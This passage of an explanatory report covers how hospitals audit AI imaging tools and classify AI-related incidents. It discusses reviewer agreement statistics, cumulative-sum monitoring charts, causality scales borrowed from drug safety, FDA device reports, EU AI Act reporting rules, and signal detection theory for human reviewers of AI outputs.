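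Bender and colleagues (2012), in *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, tested how consistently radiologists use these scores. They took 25 cases from a hospital's quality database in which one radiologist had disputed another's reading. They removed the reports and the names, described each discrepancy, and asked 21 radiologists to score it from 1 (no discrepancy) to 4 (a mistake a radiologist should almost never make). Kappa was 0.11, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.16.

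Scores of 3 and 4 lead to further review, so small differences within each half of the scale might not matter much. Kappa rose only to 0.20 when Bender and colleagues ignored those differences and reduced the scores to "review" or "no review". In 20 of the 25 cases, the 21 radiologists did not all agree on whether there had been a discrepancy, though a single dissenter was enough to count as disagreement. Health Imaging quotes the researchers' conclusion that the scoring system "has little worth".

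Other studies found much higher agreement. In *Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology*, specialists who scored discrepancies in scans of bones and joints reached a kappa of 0.93. Two radiologists in *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT*, a study of a bone marrow cancer, reached 0.67. These reviewers worked within a single specialty, and most of their cases contained no important discrepancy, so many decisions were easy to agree on. Bender's radiologists saw only disputed cases. An AI audit that sends only conflicts to an expert is more like Bender's study, so a hospital should not expect agreement as high as in the other two.

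The expert can also be wrong. The bone and joint specialists had important disagreements with the original report in 26% of 2,326 examinations. Pathology results later settled 407 of the most serious disagreements. The specialist had been right in 82% of them, so an auditor who automatically sided with the specialist would have been wrong in the other 18%.

Social pressure may also affect the scores. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* contrasts the low rates of criticism in everyday peer review with blinded studies, where radiologists have disagreed in 30% or more of cases. Everyday work includes more normal scans, which explains part of the difference, but some researchers also blame a reluctance to criticise colleagues. Reviewers may be less reluctant to criticise software, in which case an audit that compares the tool with a colleague's report would favour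 the colleague. Hiding which reading came from the tool would prevent this.

### The audit for collapsed lungs

The Royal College of Radiologists' audit protocol for collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) has two versions. In the simple version, the auditor checks every chest X-ray that the tool flagged over some period. This shows how many flags were right, but not which collapses the tool missed. In the fuller version, the auditor uses a text search to find reports that mention a collapsed lung and compares them with the tool's outputs. An expert radiologist then examines the cases where the two disagree.

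The hospital first runs the audit in shadow mode. One aim is to find out how many collapsed lungs the tool would have added to those the radiologists found:

enhanced detection rate = collapses that the report missed and the tool found / all confirmed collapses

This figure depends heavily on the expert. In an invented audit of 1,000 X-rays, the tool and the report both find a collapse in 40. The tool alone flags 10 more, and the report alone mentions 8 more, all of them real. Two experts differ only in how readily they accept a faint line at the edge of the lung as a collapse.

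| | Report taken as correct | Lenient expert | Strict expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-only flags accepted as real (of 10) | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| All confirmed collapses | 48 | 54 | 51 |
| Tool's sensitivity | 83% | 85% | 84% |
| Share of the tool's flags that are right | 80% | 92% | 86% |
| Enhanced detection rate | 0% | 11% | 6% |

The sensitivity hardly changes, but the tool appears almost twice as useful to the lenient expert as to the strict one. The left column reflects an ambiguity in the College's protocol, which defines a false positive as a flag that the report does not confirm, but also sends such flags to an expert, who may find that the tool was right. Hospitals that follow different parts of the protocol could publish a figure of 80% or 92% for the same flags.

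After deploying the tool, the hospital repeats the audit. It also checks whether emergency doctors noted the collapsed lung before the radiologist's report arrived, since the tool might help them recognize it earlier. But radiologists can now see the tool's outputs while they write their reports, so the reports are no longer an independent check. If radiologists start copying the tool's mistakes, their reports will match its outputs more often and the tool will seem to have improved. A hospital could guard against this by having someone reread a random sample of X-rays without seeing the outputs.

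### Deciding whether a change is real

When the disagreement rate rises from 3% to 8%, as in the College's illustration, one manager might see a rate that has more than doubled and another might see five extra cases. How seriously to take it depends first on the size of the audits. A simple test divides the change by the amount of random variation to expect:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[2p(1 − p) / n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, p is their average and n is the number of cases in each audit. If the underlying rate hasn't changed, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about one time in 20.

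With 100 cases per audit, the disagreements rise from 3 to 8 and z is about 1.6, so the change could easily be due to chance. With 500 cases, they rise from 15 to 40 and z is about 3.5, a change that would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand pairs of audits. A hospital needs about 325 cases in each audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 3% to 8%, and with only 100 it would usually miss the rise.

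A large z makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't show that the tool is at fault. Suppose a hospital audits 500 X-rays in spring and 500 in autumn, and the tool and the radiologists perform identically both times. In each batch, the tool flags 15 X-rays that the radiologists clearly reported as normal, and 25 that they reported with a hedged phrase like "possible small pneumothorax". The spring reviewer counts a hedged report as agreeing with the tool and records 15 disagreements, or 3%. A new reviewer in autumn counts it as disagreeing and records 40, or 8%. The z is again 3.5, and larger audits would make the hospital more confident, wrongly, that the tool had got worse.

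The College notes that an audit meant only to detect change may not need an expert to settle every conflict, provided that staff use the same method each time. A change of reviewer breaks that condition. The simplest check is to give the autumn reviewer some of the spring X-rays, undated and mixed in with the new ones. If the reviewer finds 8% disagreement in the spring batch too, the difference comes from a change in the reviewing standard rather than in the tool.

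Sometimes the change is obvious but its cause lies outside the tool. In the College's mammography example, the recall rate of a breast-screening AI tripled after a routine upgrade to the mammography system's software. The upgrade had altered the contrast and processing of the images, so the tool needed a new threshold. A department that logged only changes to the AI would not have found the cause in its log. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, looked for such differences across British screening equipment, using the images of a test object that staff already take for quality control. This kind of check can reveal a changed setting before anyone has to infer it from the tool's behaviour.

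The size of a change also differs from its importance. In the College's lung nodule example, the two software versions gave different counts in 80% of cases, but the measured sizes differed enough to alter follow-up in only about 20% of patients. A committee could quote either figure, and the first makes the change seem more urgent.

### How a cumulative-sum chart works

If a hospital audits a tool every six months, a fault can go unnoticed for nearly half a year. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart instead adds up evidence after every case and sets off an alarm when the total reaches a limit. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used such charts to watch how often two commercial tools reported each finding on chest X-rays. A chart that looks for a doubling of the odds of a flag works as follows:

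1. From a baseline period, estimate the probability p that the tool will flag each new X-ray, given the patient's age and sex.
2. Score each new X-ray by how much better the result fits doubled odds than unchanged ones. A flag scores ln[2 / (1 + p)], which is positive. No flag scores ln[1 / (1 + p)], which is slightly negative.
3. Add the score to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it falls below zero.
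4. Sound the alarm when the total reaches a limit chosen in advance.

If the tool normally flags 10% of X-rays, doubling the odds means flagging about 18%. Each flag then adds 0.60 to the total and each X-ray without a flag subtracts 0.10. While the tool is stable, the subtractions outweigh the additions and the total stays near zero. Here is a short run with a limit of 2:

| X-ray | Flagged? | Score | Running total |
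|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | No | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | No | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| 5 | Yes | +0.60 | 1.00 |
| 6 | Yes | +0.60 | 1.60 |
| 7 | No | −0.10 | 1.50 |
| 8 | Yes | +0.60 | 2.10 (alarm) |

The adjustment for age and sex gives more weight to flags that were less likely. A flag adds 0.67 if the patient's expected probability of being flagged was 2%, but only 0.43 if it was 30%. This stops an ordinary run of elderly patients from setting off the alarm.

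A limit of 2 would be too low in practice, because even a stable tool would set off an alarm every few hundred X-rays. A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays true ones. Luis and colleagues simulated 5,000 runs of a stable tool for each finding and chose the limit that about 5% of the runs crossed. They also ran charts to detect the opposite fault, a halving of the odds.

### What FAMOS found at two sites

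Luis and colleagues installed FAMOS, a monitoring platform, at two British hospital trusts and fed it 898 past X-rays at one and 564 at the other. No patient's care depended on the results. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

The charts for most findings stayed within their limits, but the first site had four alarms. One tool reported a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two changes to the aorta, the body's main artery, less often. The other tool reported more masses in the centre of the chest. The researchers acknowledge that some of these alarms may be due to chance, because they ran many charts without correcting for how many they ran. If each chart has a 5% false alarm rate, a hospital running 40 independent charts on a stable tool should expect two false alarms and has an 87% chance of at least one. The researchers also adjusted only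 for age and sex, so a change in patients' conditions could look like a change in the tool.

Nobody knows whether the second site would have had similar alarms, because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and the team extracted the second site's data too late.

FAMOS also looked for unusual images and flagged 78 of the 898 at the first site. Most had real problems, such as poor patient positioning. But the team had set the cut-off near the level that the most unusual 10% of images would exceed, so the number of alerts reflects that setting as much as the quality of the X-rays.

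The two sites differed most in how staff responded to the tools. Four readers at each site reviewed 180 X-rays over three months, in ten sessions of 18, and accepted the tool's output for an X-ray only if they agreed with every finding. At the first site, where the readers were mostly experienced radiographers working in dedicated sessions, agreement started at about 72% and did not rise. At the second, where junior doctors fitted the reviews around their clinical duties, the fitted trend in agreement rose from about 70% to just over 80% (p = 0.020).

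Luis and colleagues ran a simpler CUSUM chart for each of these readers. With a usual agreement rate of 70%, accepting an output adds 0.3 to the reader's total and rejecting one subtracts 0.7, so a reader who accepts 15 of 18 outputs gains 2.4 points in that session. None of the eight readers crossed a control limit. At the second site, one reader's total climbed towards the upper limit while another's gradually fell.

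So the same decisions gave a statistically significant trend but no alarm on the readers' charts. Both results can be correct, because pooling the four readers can reveal a shared change too small to show up in any one of them. But the trend assumes that all four changed at the same rate, although their charts moved in different directions. With so few readers, the p-value of 0.020 may overstate the evidence. A manager might call for retraining after seeing only the trend, but would probably do nothing after seeing only the charts.

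Even a real rise would be hard to interpret. The junior doctors may have begun to accept outputs without checking them (automation bias), or they may have learned that the tool was usually right. Luis and colleagues had no reference standard to tell these apart. They also can't say whether the sites differed because of the readers' experience, workload or something else.

### What an automatic alarm leaves to people

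An automatic alarm removes one judgement, which is whether the latest figures look bad enough to worry about. With the same data and settings, the chart crosses its limit at the same X-ray whoever is on duty. The timing of the alarm doesn't depend on whether an anxious manager sees a trend in three unlucky days or a busy one waits another month before calling it a problem.

People still choose which findings to watch, how large a change to look for, how many false alarms to tolerate and which period to use as the baseline. If the tool was already faulty during the baseline period, the fault will look normal on the chart. Two hospitals with different settings could get quite different alarms from the same platform, and each would probably regard its own as objective.

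Someone also has to investigate why an alarm went off, since too many flags can result from sicker patients, a new scanner, a software fault or chance. The investigator chooses which explanation to test first and which X-rays to pull, then asks a radiologist whether the flags were right, and the answer again depends on which radiologist is asked.

The decision to suspend the tool is the hardest to automate. The College leaves the threshold to each hospital. Luis and colleagues tested no response to their alarms, and say that future work should define and validate the thresholds for escalation. Suppose a tool that moves urgent X-rays up the queue starts flagging twice as many. One manager may suspend it because real emergencies now wait behind false ones, while another may keep it running because, without it, every patient would wait in order of arrival. The hospital needs to know how long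 urgent patients wait with and without the tool to choose between them, and a chart of flag rates does not show this.

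## Classifying errors and incidents

After an alarm or a complaint, reviewers have to decide whether an incident occurred, whether the AI contributed to it, how severe it was and whether anyone must report it. They often make all four judgements in one conversation and then cannot tell which ones they disagree about.

In an invented case, a man goes to an emergency department after a fall. An AI tool that looks for collapsed lungs does not flag his chest X-ray. The doctor on duty sees no flag, reads the X-ray as normal and sends him home. Two days later he returns, short of breath. The hospital drains the air from around his lung and keeps him for three nights, and he recovers fully. A radiologist rereads the first X-ray and finds a faint line at the edge of the lung that both the tool and the doctor missed. Two careful reviewers then receive the same file.

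| Judgement | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Did an incident occur? | Yes. The tool was wrong and the patient's treatment was late. | No. The supplier states that the tool misses 15% of collapses, and this one was faint. |
| Did the AI contribute? | Yes. The doctor may have looked less carefully because there was no flag. | No. The doctor looked at the X-ray and missed the same line. |
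| How severe was it? | Serious. The patient needed a procedure and three nights in hospital. | Moderate. The delay was two days and he recovered fully. |
| Must anyone report it? | Yes | No |

Neither reviewer has misread anything. If disagreements on the four judgements were independent, even reviewers who agreed on each one in 90% of cases would agree on all four in only about 66% (0.9⁴).

### Whether an incident occurred

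*Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a protocol for a review of clinical trials, distinguishes an adverse event from an AI error. An adverse event is a bad outcome during or after a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. An AI error is an inaccurate output. Both reviewers agree that the case contains an adverse event and an AI error, but they disagree about whether that makes it an incident.

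The Royal College of Radiologists' definition of an incident includes any event that affected a person's diagnosis. Reviewer A thinks the missing flag affected this diagnosis, and Reviewer B thinks it changed nothing. They must therefore decide whether the AI contributed before they can decide whether there was an incident. A hospital could avoid this problem by logging every AI error that precedes a bad outcome and examining the cause later. Its count would still not match everyone else's, because public incident databases also differ in what they include, as Rao, Keller and colleagues report.

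Many cases like this one never reach a reviewer. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* explains that problems with medical devices go unreported when staff do not recognise the device's part in the event, do not know how to report it, or work where reporting is rare. A doctor who missed the same faint line has little reason to suspect the tool. Incident logs therefore probably undercount the errors that people and AI make together.

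### Whether the AI contributed

To judge the tool's contribution, the reviewers need to know what the doctor would have done without it. Nobody can find that out for this doctor. The hospital could, however, show the X-ray to many other doctors, half of them with the tool's output and half without. Suppose that 30% miss the collapse when they see that the tool has not flagged it, and 20% miss it when they have no tool. If a missing flag never helps a doctor to find a collapse, then

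share of misses due to the tool = (30% − 20%) / 30% = 33%

Of the doctors who had the tool and missed the line, one in three missed it because the flag was missing. Two reviewers can accept this 33% figure and still disagree about the AI's role, because they require different degrees of certainty. Reviewer A, who asks whether the AI may have contributed, would answer yes, while Reviewer B, who asks whether it probably did, would answer no.

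Drug safety experts have faced this problem for decades, because patients who fall ill after taking a medicine might have fallen ill anyway. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* argues that people who monitor medical AI should borrow from drug safety practice.

In 1981, Naranjo and colleagues had two physicians and four pharmacists judge 63 suspected drug reactions as definite, probable, possible or doubtful. Using their own judgement, pairs of raters agreed on 38% to 63% of the cases, with kappas from 0.21 to 0.40. Weeks later, they judged the same cases again using a ten-question scale. The questions include whether the event followed the drug, whether it eased when the patient stopped taking the drug and whether anything else could explain it. Each answer earns points, and the total determines the category. With the scale, pairs agreed on 83% to 92% of the cases, with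 kappas from 0.69 to 0.86.

No comparison group judged the cases a second time without the scale, so some of the gain may have come from practice. A points system can also lead raters to agree when they know little about the cause. If the record shows only that the event followed the drug, each rater scores 2 for that and 0 for everything unknown, and a total of 2 means "possible".

The other widely used scheme comes from the World Health Organization and its monitoring centre in Uppsala (WHO-UMC). Assessors use written criteria instead of points to place each case in a category from "certain" to "unlikely", with further categories for cases that lack information. In 2017, Mouton and colleagues had four raters assess 48 drug-event pairs with this scheme and with a newer tool from Liverpool. Kappa was about 0.6 with the WHO-UMC scheme and about 0.5 with the Liverpool tool, whose developers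 had reported high agreement when they used it themselves.

A scale for judging whether a drug caused a reaction would need changes before it suited AI. Doctors can sometimes test a suspected reaction by giving the drug again. When an AI tool fails to flag a collapsed lung on an X-ray, the closest equivalent is to run the X-ray through the tool again. That would show whether the tool still misses the collapse, but not whether the missing flag influenced the doctor.

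### What device reports reveal about AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of problems with medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. For *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports (2024)*, reviewers read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25%) were potentially related to the AI and that another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. An analyst could therefore classify between 25% and 60% of the reports as potentially related to the AI, depending on how many of the unclear ones they counted.

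Whether an event counts as an AI incident also depends on what the rater considers part of the AI system. *Macquarie University's AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* summarises an analysis of 266 events from the same database. Problems acquiring data for the AI, such as an unusable scan, accounted for 82% of the events, and problems with the device, including its algorithms, for 11%. A rater who counts only algorithm failures would find few AI incidents in this set, while one who also counts bad input would include most of the events.

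*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes much of the information about AI devices in the MAUDE database as inaccurate, vague or misleading. Some reports are labeled "malfunction" even though they attribute the problem to user error, so the label alone does not establish what kind of error occurred. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports using an international list of 27 main types of device problem, with a single type for all software problems. A count of that type would mix an AI tool's wrong predictions with ordinary bugs.

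Incident reports from before and after a device acquires AI are hard to compare. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a navigation system for sinus surgery whose maker added machine learning in 2021. The device had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has received many more since. The AI may be responsible, but reports can also rise because more surgeons use a device or because publicity prompts them to report. To separate these explanations, an investigator would need to know how many operations used each version and what happened in the individual cases.

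### Classifying the technical cause

Engineers who run AI services also classify failures, usually by which part of the system broke. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) sorted 156 serious failures at Microsoft into four groups: infrastructure, model configuration, operations and the inference engine (the software that runs the models). Two raters first labelled about a fifth of the incidents, discussed their differences and refined a rulebook. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. To check consistency, the team drew 31 incidents at random, about six from each engineer, and labelled them again.

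Kappa was 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.00. Ranganathan and colleagues report raw agreement of about 90%, but with their mix of categories, a kappa of 0.89 implies 29 matches out of 31, or 94%. They do not say whether a different engineer relabelled each incident. If some engineers relabelled their own, kappa partly measures how consistent each engineer was with their own earlier labels.

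Many incidents have several causes, and under the rulebook, reviewers choose the one that appears first in the incident summary. This makes labels more consistent, but it gives the summary's writer much of the control over the result. Two reviewers could agree perfectly that the collapsed lung was a tool failure if the summary began "The tool did not flag the X-ray", or that it was a clinical error if the summary began "The doctor discharged the patient".

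Bajaj (2026) found even higher agreement in *Evaluation Blindness*, which sorts 50 failures of AI systems into six classes. Bajaj gave an engineer at Meta the class definitions and descriptions of 20 incidents, but withheld her own labels. The two agreed on all 20, for a kappa of 1.00. With so few incidents, however, the true rate of agreement could be as low as 83%.

Four of the 20 incidents were ambiguous. In two, a model had invented legal advice or citations, which could count as a model failure because of how it happened or as a compliance failure because of the legal consequences. Both raters chose compliance failure. In another, involving an error by a Waymo self-driving car, both chose evaluation failure because the description attributed the error to a gap in testing. The engineer therefore showed that someone else could apply the definitions to these descriptions, but classification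 is harder for a reviewer who has to work out the cause from logs and interviews.

Bajaj discloses that the engineer had also written a paper she cites. The labels may still be right, but two people who already think about failures in similar ways are likely to agree more than two strangers. The check also covered only the classes. Bajaj's main finding is that 53% of the 36 incidents from public sources were silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired, and she alone judged which incidents were silent.

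### Agreement on a larger set of incidents

Agreement was lower in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed or might have harmed children. After a pilot, two team members coded the incidents independently, and the researchers measured their agreement on a random 150 before the two discussed their differences.

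| Judgement | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Category of harm | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.73 |
| Main way in which the system failed | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.67 |
| Whether to flag a plausible worst case when harm was unconfirmed | Cohen's kappa | 0.58 |

Krippendorff advised drawing firm conclusions only from agreement scores above 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional. The coders had the most trouble distinguishing violations of social norms from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use. These distinctions depend on what someone intended or what society expects, which may not be clear from a news report.

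This disagreement affects the ranking of individual failures more than the finding that failures in how organisations deploy and govern AI dominate the reports. Norm violations were the most common single failure, with 398 incidents, and regulatory breaches accounted for another 227. The ranking could change if coders moved enough cases between these two categories. But both belong to the broader deployment and governance group, which contains 779 incidents, and moving cases between them leaves that total unchanged.

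A single label can leave out an important cause of an incident. In one example, an AI system at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a reliability failure because their rule selects the cause closest to the harm, but they also note that nobody had to confirm the detection before police responded. A reviewer who wanted to know why an ordinary error became so serious could reasonably have chosen inadequate oversight.

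### Grading severity

AI scribes draft medical notes from recorded consultations, and sometimes leave out important facts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) graded omissions as critical if they could change a patient's care, supporting if they weakened the record and peripheral if they hardly mattered. Two language models from different companies graded each fact under written rules, and the lower grade was used when the models disagreed. A physician then graded 20 of the facts without seeing the models' answers.

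| Models' grade | Physician: critical | Physician: supporting | Physician: peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Supporting | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Peripheral | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The physician and the models gave the same grade to 14 facts and were one grade apart on the other six. Weighted kappa was 0.63 (interval 0.32 to 0.86). A hospital that investigates only critical omissions needs agreement on which omissions are critical, and kappa for that distinction was 0.39. The models' grades would have led to seven investigations and the physician's to four, with only three in common.

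The physician co-wrote the paper and designed the instruments, and the team builds evaluation tools commercially. An outside clinician later applied the same rules to 12 other findings. The clinician's grades matched the existing ones on nine findings and differed by one step on the other three. This is some evidence that other people can apply the rules and reach similar grades, although when the two clinicians disagreed with the existing grades, they tended to do so in opposite directions.

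In another test, the physician graded 24 facts that an AI pipeline had already graded. The sample deliberately included many that the pipeline had graded critical, so its weighted kappa of 0.28 is not comparable with 0.63. The physician initially agreed on three of 15 facts that the pipeline had graded critical, and changed five more to critical after reading the pipeline's reasons. In one of those five, the patient had a cough along with findings in the calf that suggested a blood clot.

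The physician had graded all 24 facts, each with a full transcript, in under eight minutes, and may have missed context that the pipeline's reasons supplied. Seeing those reasons may also have pulled the physician towards the pipeline's answers. Fox and colleagues rightly report both sets of grades, since the later set no longer measures independent agreement.

Severity can also depend on details that the label doesn't show. The physician considered the failure to note normal pulses borderline but supporting, and said it would have been critical if the pulses had been absent. Microsoft's severity ratings don't measure harm alone. An incident rated 2.5 was as damaging as one rated 2, but staff resolved it during business hours.

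### Why people may agree more on cause than on severity

A technical failure often leaves direct evidence. If a server stops responding, the logs record a timeout that two engineers who know the system can both look up. Grading severity, however, requires a prediction or a value judgement. Reviewer A graded the collapsed lung by the treatment it required, and Reviewer B graded it by the patient's recovery. A third reviewer might grade it by what could have happened if the patient had lived alone. They could not learn from more log data which of these the hospital cares about.

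Assigning responsibility also requires judging what people ought to have done. Even if the reviewers knew exactly how the missing flag affected the doctor, they could disagree about whether a doctor should rely on such a tool or whether the hospital should have provided more training. One could blame the supplier and the other the hospital while agreeing on all the facts about the software.

The published figures fit this explanation but do not prove it. The kappa of 0.89 for the Microsoft failures and the weighted kappa of 0.63 for omissions come from different people judging different things, and their intervals overlap. Jiao and colleagues measured both kinds of judgement on the same incidents and found slightly better agreement on the category of harm than on the failure. However, the failures in their study included breaches of social norms, which server logs do not record. Agreement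 probably depends more on whether the available record contains the answer than on whether the question concerns cause or harm.

A better test would have the same reviewers judge the same incidents for cause, severity and responsibility. The reviewers should include people who did not design the scheme, because its designers know unwritten rules. Leaving out difficult cases, or giving reviewers a summary that already states the cause, would also make the scheme look more reliable than it is.

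### Deciding whether to report

Reporting rules make these judgements legal decisions. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* summarises the American rule for medical devices, which covers deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that would be "likely to cause or contribute to" a death or serious injury if they happened again. Reviewer A could say that any wrong output is a malfunction, while Reviewer B could say that a tool with a stated miss rate of 15% has not malfunctioned when it misses a faint collapse.

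Reviewers may also interpret "likely" differently. Suppose that one in 50 missed collapses leads to a serious injury. The next miss has a 2% chance of causing one, but the next 200 misses have a 98% chance of causing at least one. A reviewer who thinks about the next patient may decide not to report, while one who thinks about every hospital that uses the tool may report.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a serious incident more broadly, as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system, normally the company that supplies it, to report serious incidents to the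 national authority. The reporting deadlines start when the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Latest time for a report | Words that need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days | "serious and irreversible" |
| Death | 10 days | "suspects" a causal relationship |
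| Any other serious incident | 15 days | "serious harm"; "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link |

These are outer limits. For most incidents, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it may send an incomplete report first. Reviewers could disagree about whether a 33% chance that the missing flag made the difference is a reasonable likelihood. The word "indirectly" favours reporting, and the European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 gives the example of a faulty image analysis that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. It is less clear whether to report a case in which the doctor might have made the same mistake anyway.

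"Becomes aware" is just as hard to apply. Suppose that on 3 March a supplier receives an email about a possible miss, on 20 March it confirms the miss, and on 10 April it concludes that the miss probably contributed to the harm. The 15-day deadline could be 18 March, 4 April or 25 April, depending on when the supplier became aware. The definition supports the later dates because an event counts as a serious incident only if the AI led to the harm, so a cautious lawyer could argue that the supplier was not aware of one until it had judged the cause. Someone who wanted problems reported to the authority early would count from the email.

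Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, so the reporting duty should have little practical effect until those dates.

The collapsed-lung tool would mostly fall under different rules even after those dates. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, AI medical devices need an Article 73 report only for breaches of fundamental rights, because EU device law already requires reports of harm to health. Device law also covers incidents that "might have led" to serious harm, while the AI Act's definition covers only harm that has happened. If another doctor had spotted the line before the patient left, Reviewer A could still argue for a report under device law.

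## Finding out why decision-makers disagree

The remedy for a disagreement between reviewers depends on its cause. Suppose two reviewers read the same file on a missed collapsed lung and reach opposite verdicts. Training helps only if one of them lacks skill. It doesn't help if only one of them knew a relevant fact, or if they disagree about which kind of error matters more. There are five common causes, each with its own test.

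| Cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different information | Give everyone the same complete file and ask again | Show everyone the missing facts |
| Change within one person | Give the same person the same case weeks later | Reference cases, written rules, or an average of several judgements |
| Different skill | Score each person on cases with known answers | Training or a second reader |
| Different thresholds for acting | Compare each person's misses and false alarms on those cases | An agreed threshold |
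| Different professional values | Fix the facts and likely outcomes, then ask what each person would do | A decision by the institution, with the dissent on record |

Running the tests in this order makes sense because a reviewer who lacks a key fact can look unskilled, and one whose verdicts keep changing cannot agree closely with anyone. Most disagreements probably have more than one cause, so the aim is to find out how much each contributes.

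### Missing facts and changing minds

When a tool's flag rate doubles in a week, two managers might disagree about what to do because only one knows that the hospital upgraded a scanner on Monday. That manager keeps the tool running, while the other suspends it. If they agree once both have the full file, they disagreed because one lacked information. Some people change their minds just from reviewing a case again, so a comparison group should reconsider the case without new facts.

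The layout of a file can matter as much as its contents. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. In one version, the reviews weren't labeled by restaurant, and the models cited this problem in about 60% of their false alarms. Adding labels eliminated that complaint, though some models still rejected correct recommendations. People may react differently, but they would face a similar problem with a list of complaints that omitted the software version.

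Raters can also disagree because they all lack the same fact and make different assumptions about it. The psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies did not know how isolated the user was or what help was available, and one of them told Jafari and colleagues that such things affect the risk. A hospital could test this by writing two versions of a message, one from a user who lives alone and one from a user who already has a therapist. If the raters agree within each version, they originally disagreed largely because they imagined different users.

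The hospital can detect changes in one reviewer's judgement by repeating cases and checking which way the verdicts change. Suppose a reviewer sees 40 outputs twice and changes ten verdicts. Five changes in each direction suggest random inconsistency. If nine of the ten go from "harmless" to "harmful", the reviewer has probably become stricter, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Averaging several judgements reduces random inconsistency, but a reviewer whose standard has shifted needs to go back to a fixed set of reference cases.

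Repeated judgments can also identify difficult cases. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* calculates, for each of a set of mammograms and spine X-rays that experts diagnosed twice, the share of experts who gave two different diagnoses. If half of a hospital's reviewers change their judgment of the same AI output, the output is probably ambiguous and there is little point in correcting individual reviewers.

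Inconsistency makes judgements less accurate as well as less predictable. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Each model used only information its clinician also had, but it applied the same weights every time.

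*Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* found that radiologists agreed with themselves more than with one another, so some of their disagreement must come from lasting differences between them rather than random inconsistency.

### Separating skill from threshold

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why reviewers with the same information might make different errors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who must spot inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The basic model assumes that each output gives the reviewer an impression of how faulty it is. Impressions of sound outputs form a bell curve, and impressions of faulty outputs form a second curve with the same width but a higher average. The reviewer flags every output whose impression exceeds a cutoff.

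Skill, or sensitivity, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Researchers write it as d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of faults caught) − z(share of sound outputs flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. The cutoff's distance from the midpoint between the curves is the criterion, c:

c = −½ [z(share of faults caught) + z(share of sound outputs flagged)]

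Three hypothetical reviewers judge the same outputs, whose faults the hospital already knows. A positive c means the reviewer needs stronger evidence before flagging anything.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults caught | 84% | 69% | 69% |
| Sound outputs wrongly flagged | 16% | 7% | 31% |
| Skill (d′) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Reviewer A flags 16% of sound outputs and 84% of faulty ones, so A's cutoff lies one standard deviation above the average sound output and one below the average faulty output. The two averages are therefore two standard deviations apart. They are also two apart for B, whose cutoff is 1.5 above the average sound output and 0.5 below the average faulty one. For C, they are only one apart, because the cutoff lies between them, 0.5 from each.

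B and C catch the same share of faults, but only C needs training. B can already tell faulty outputs from sound ones as well as A can, and needs to agree on a threshold with A. If B lowered the cutoff by half a standard deviation, B's results would match A's. C can't match A by moving the cutoff, because C would have to flag half of all sound outputs to catch 84% of the faults. A manager who looked only at the share of faults caught might send both B and C for training.

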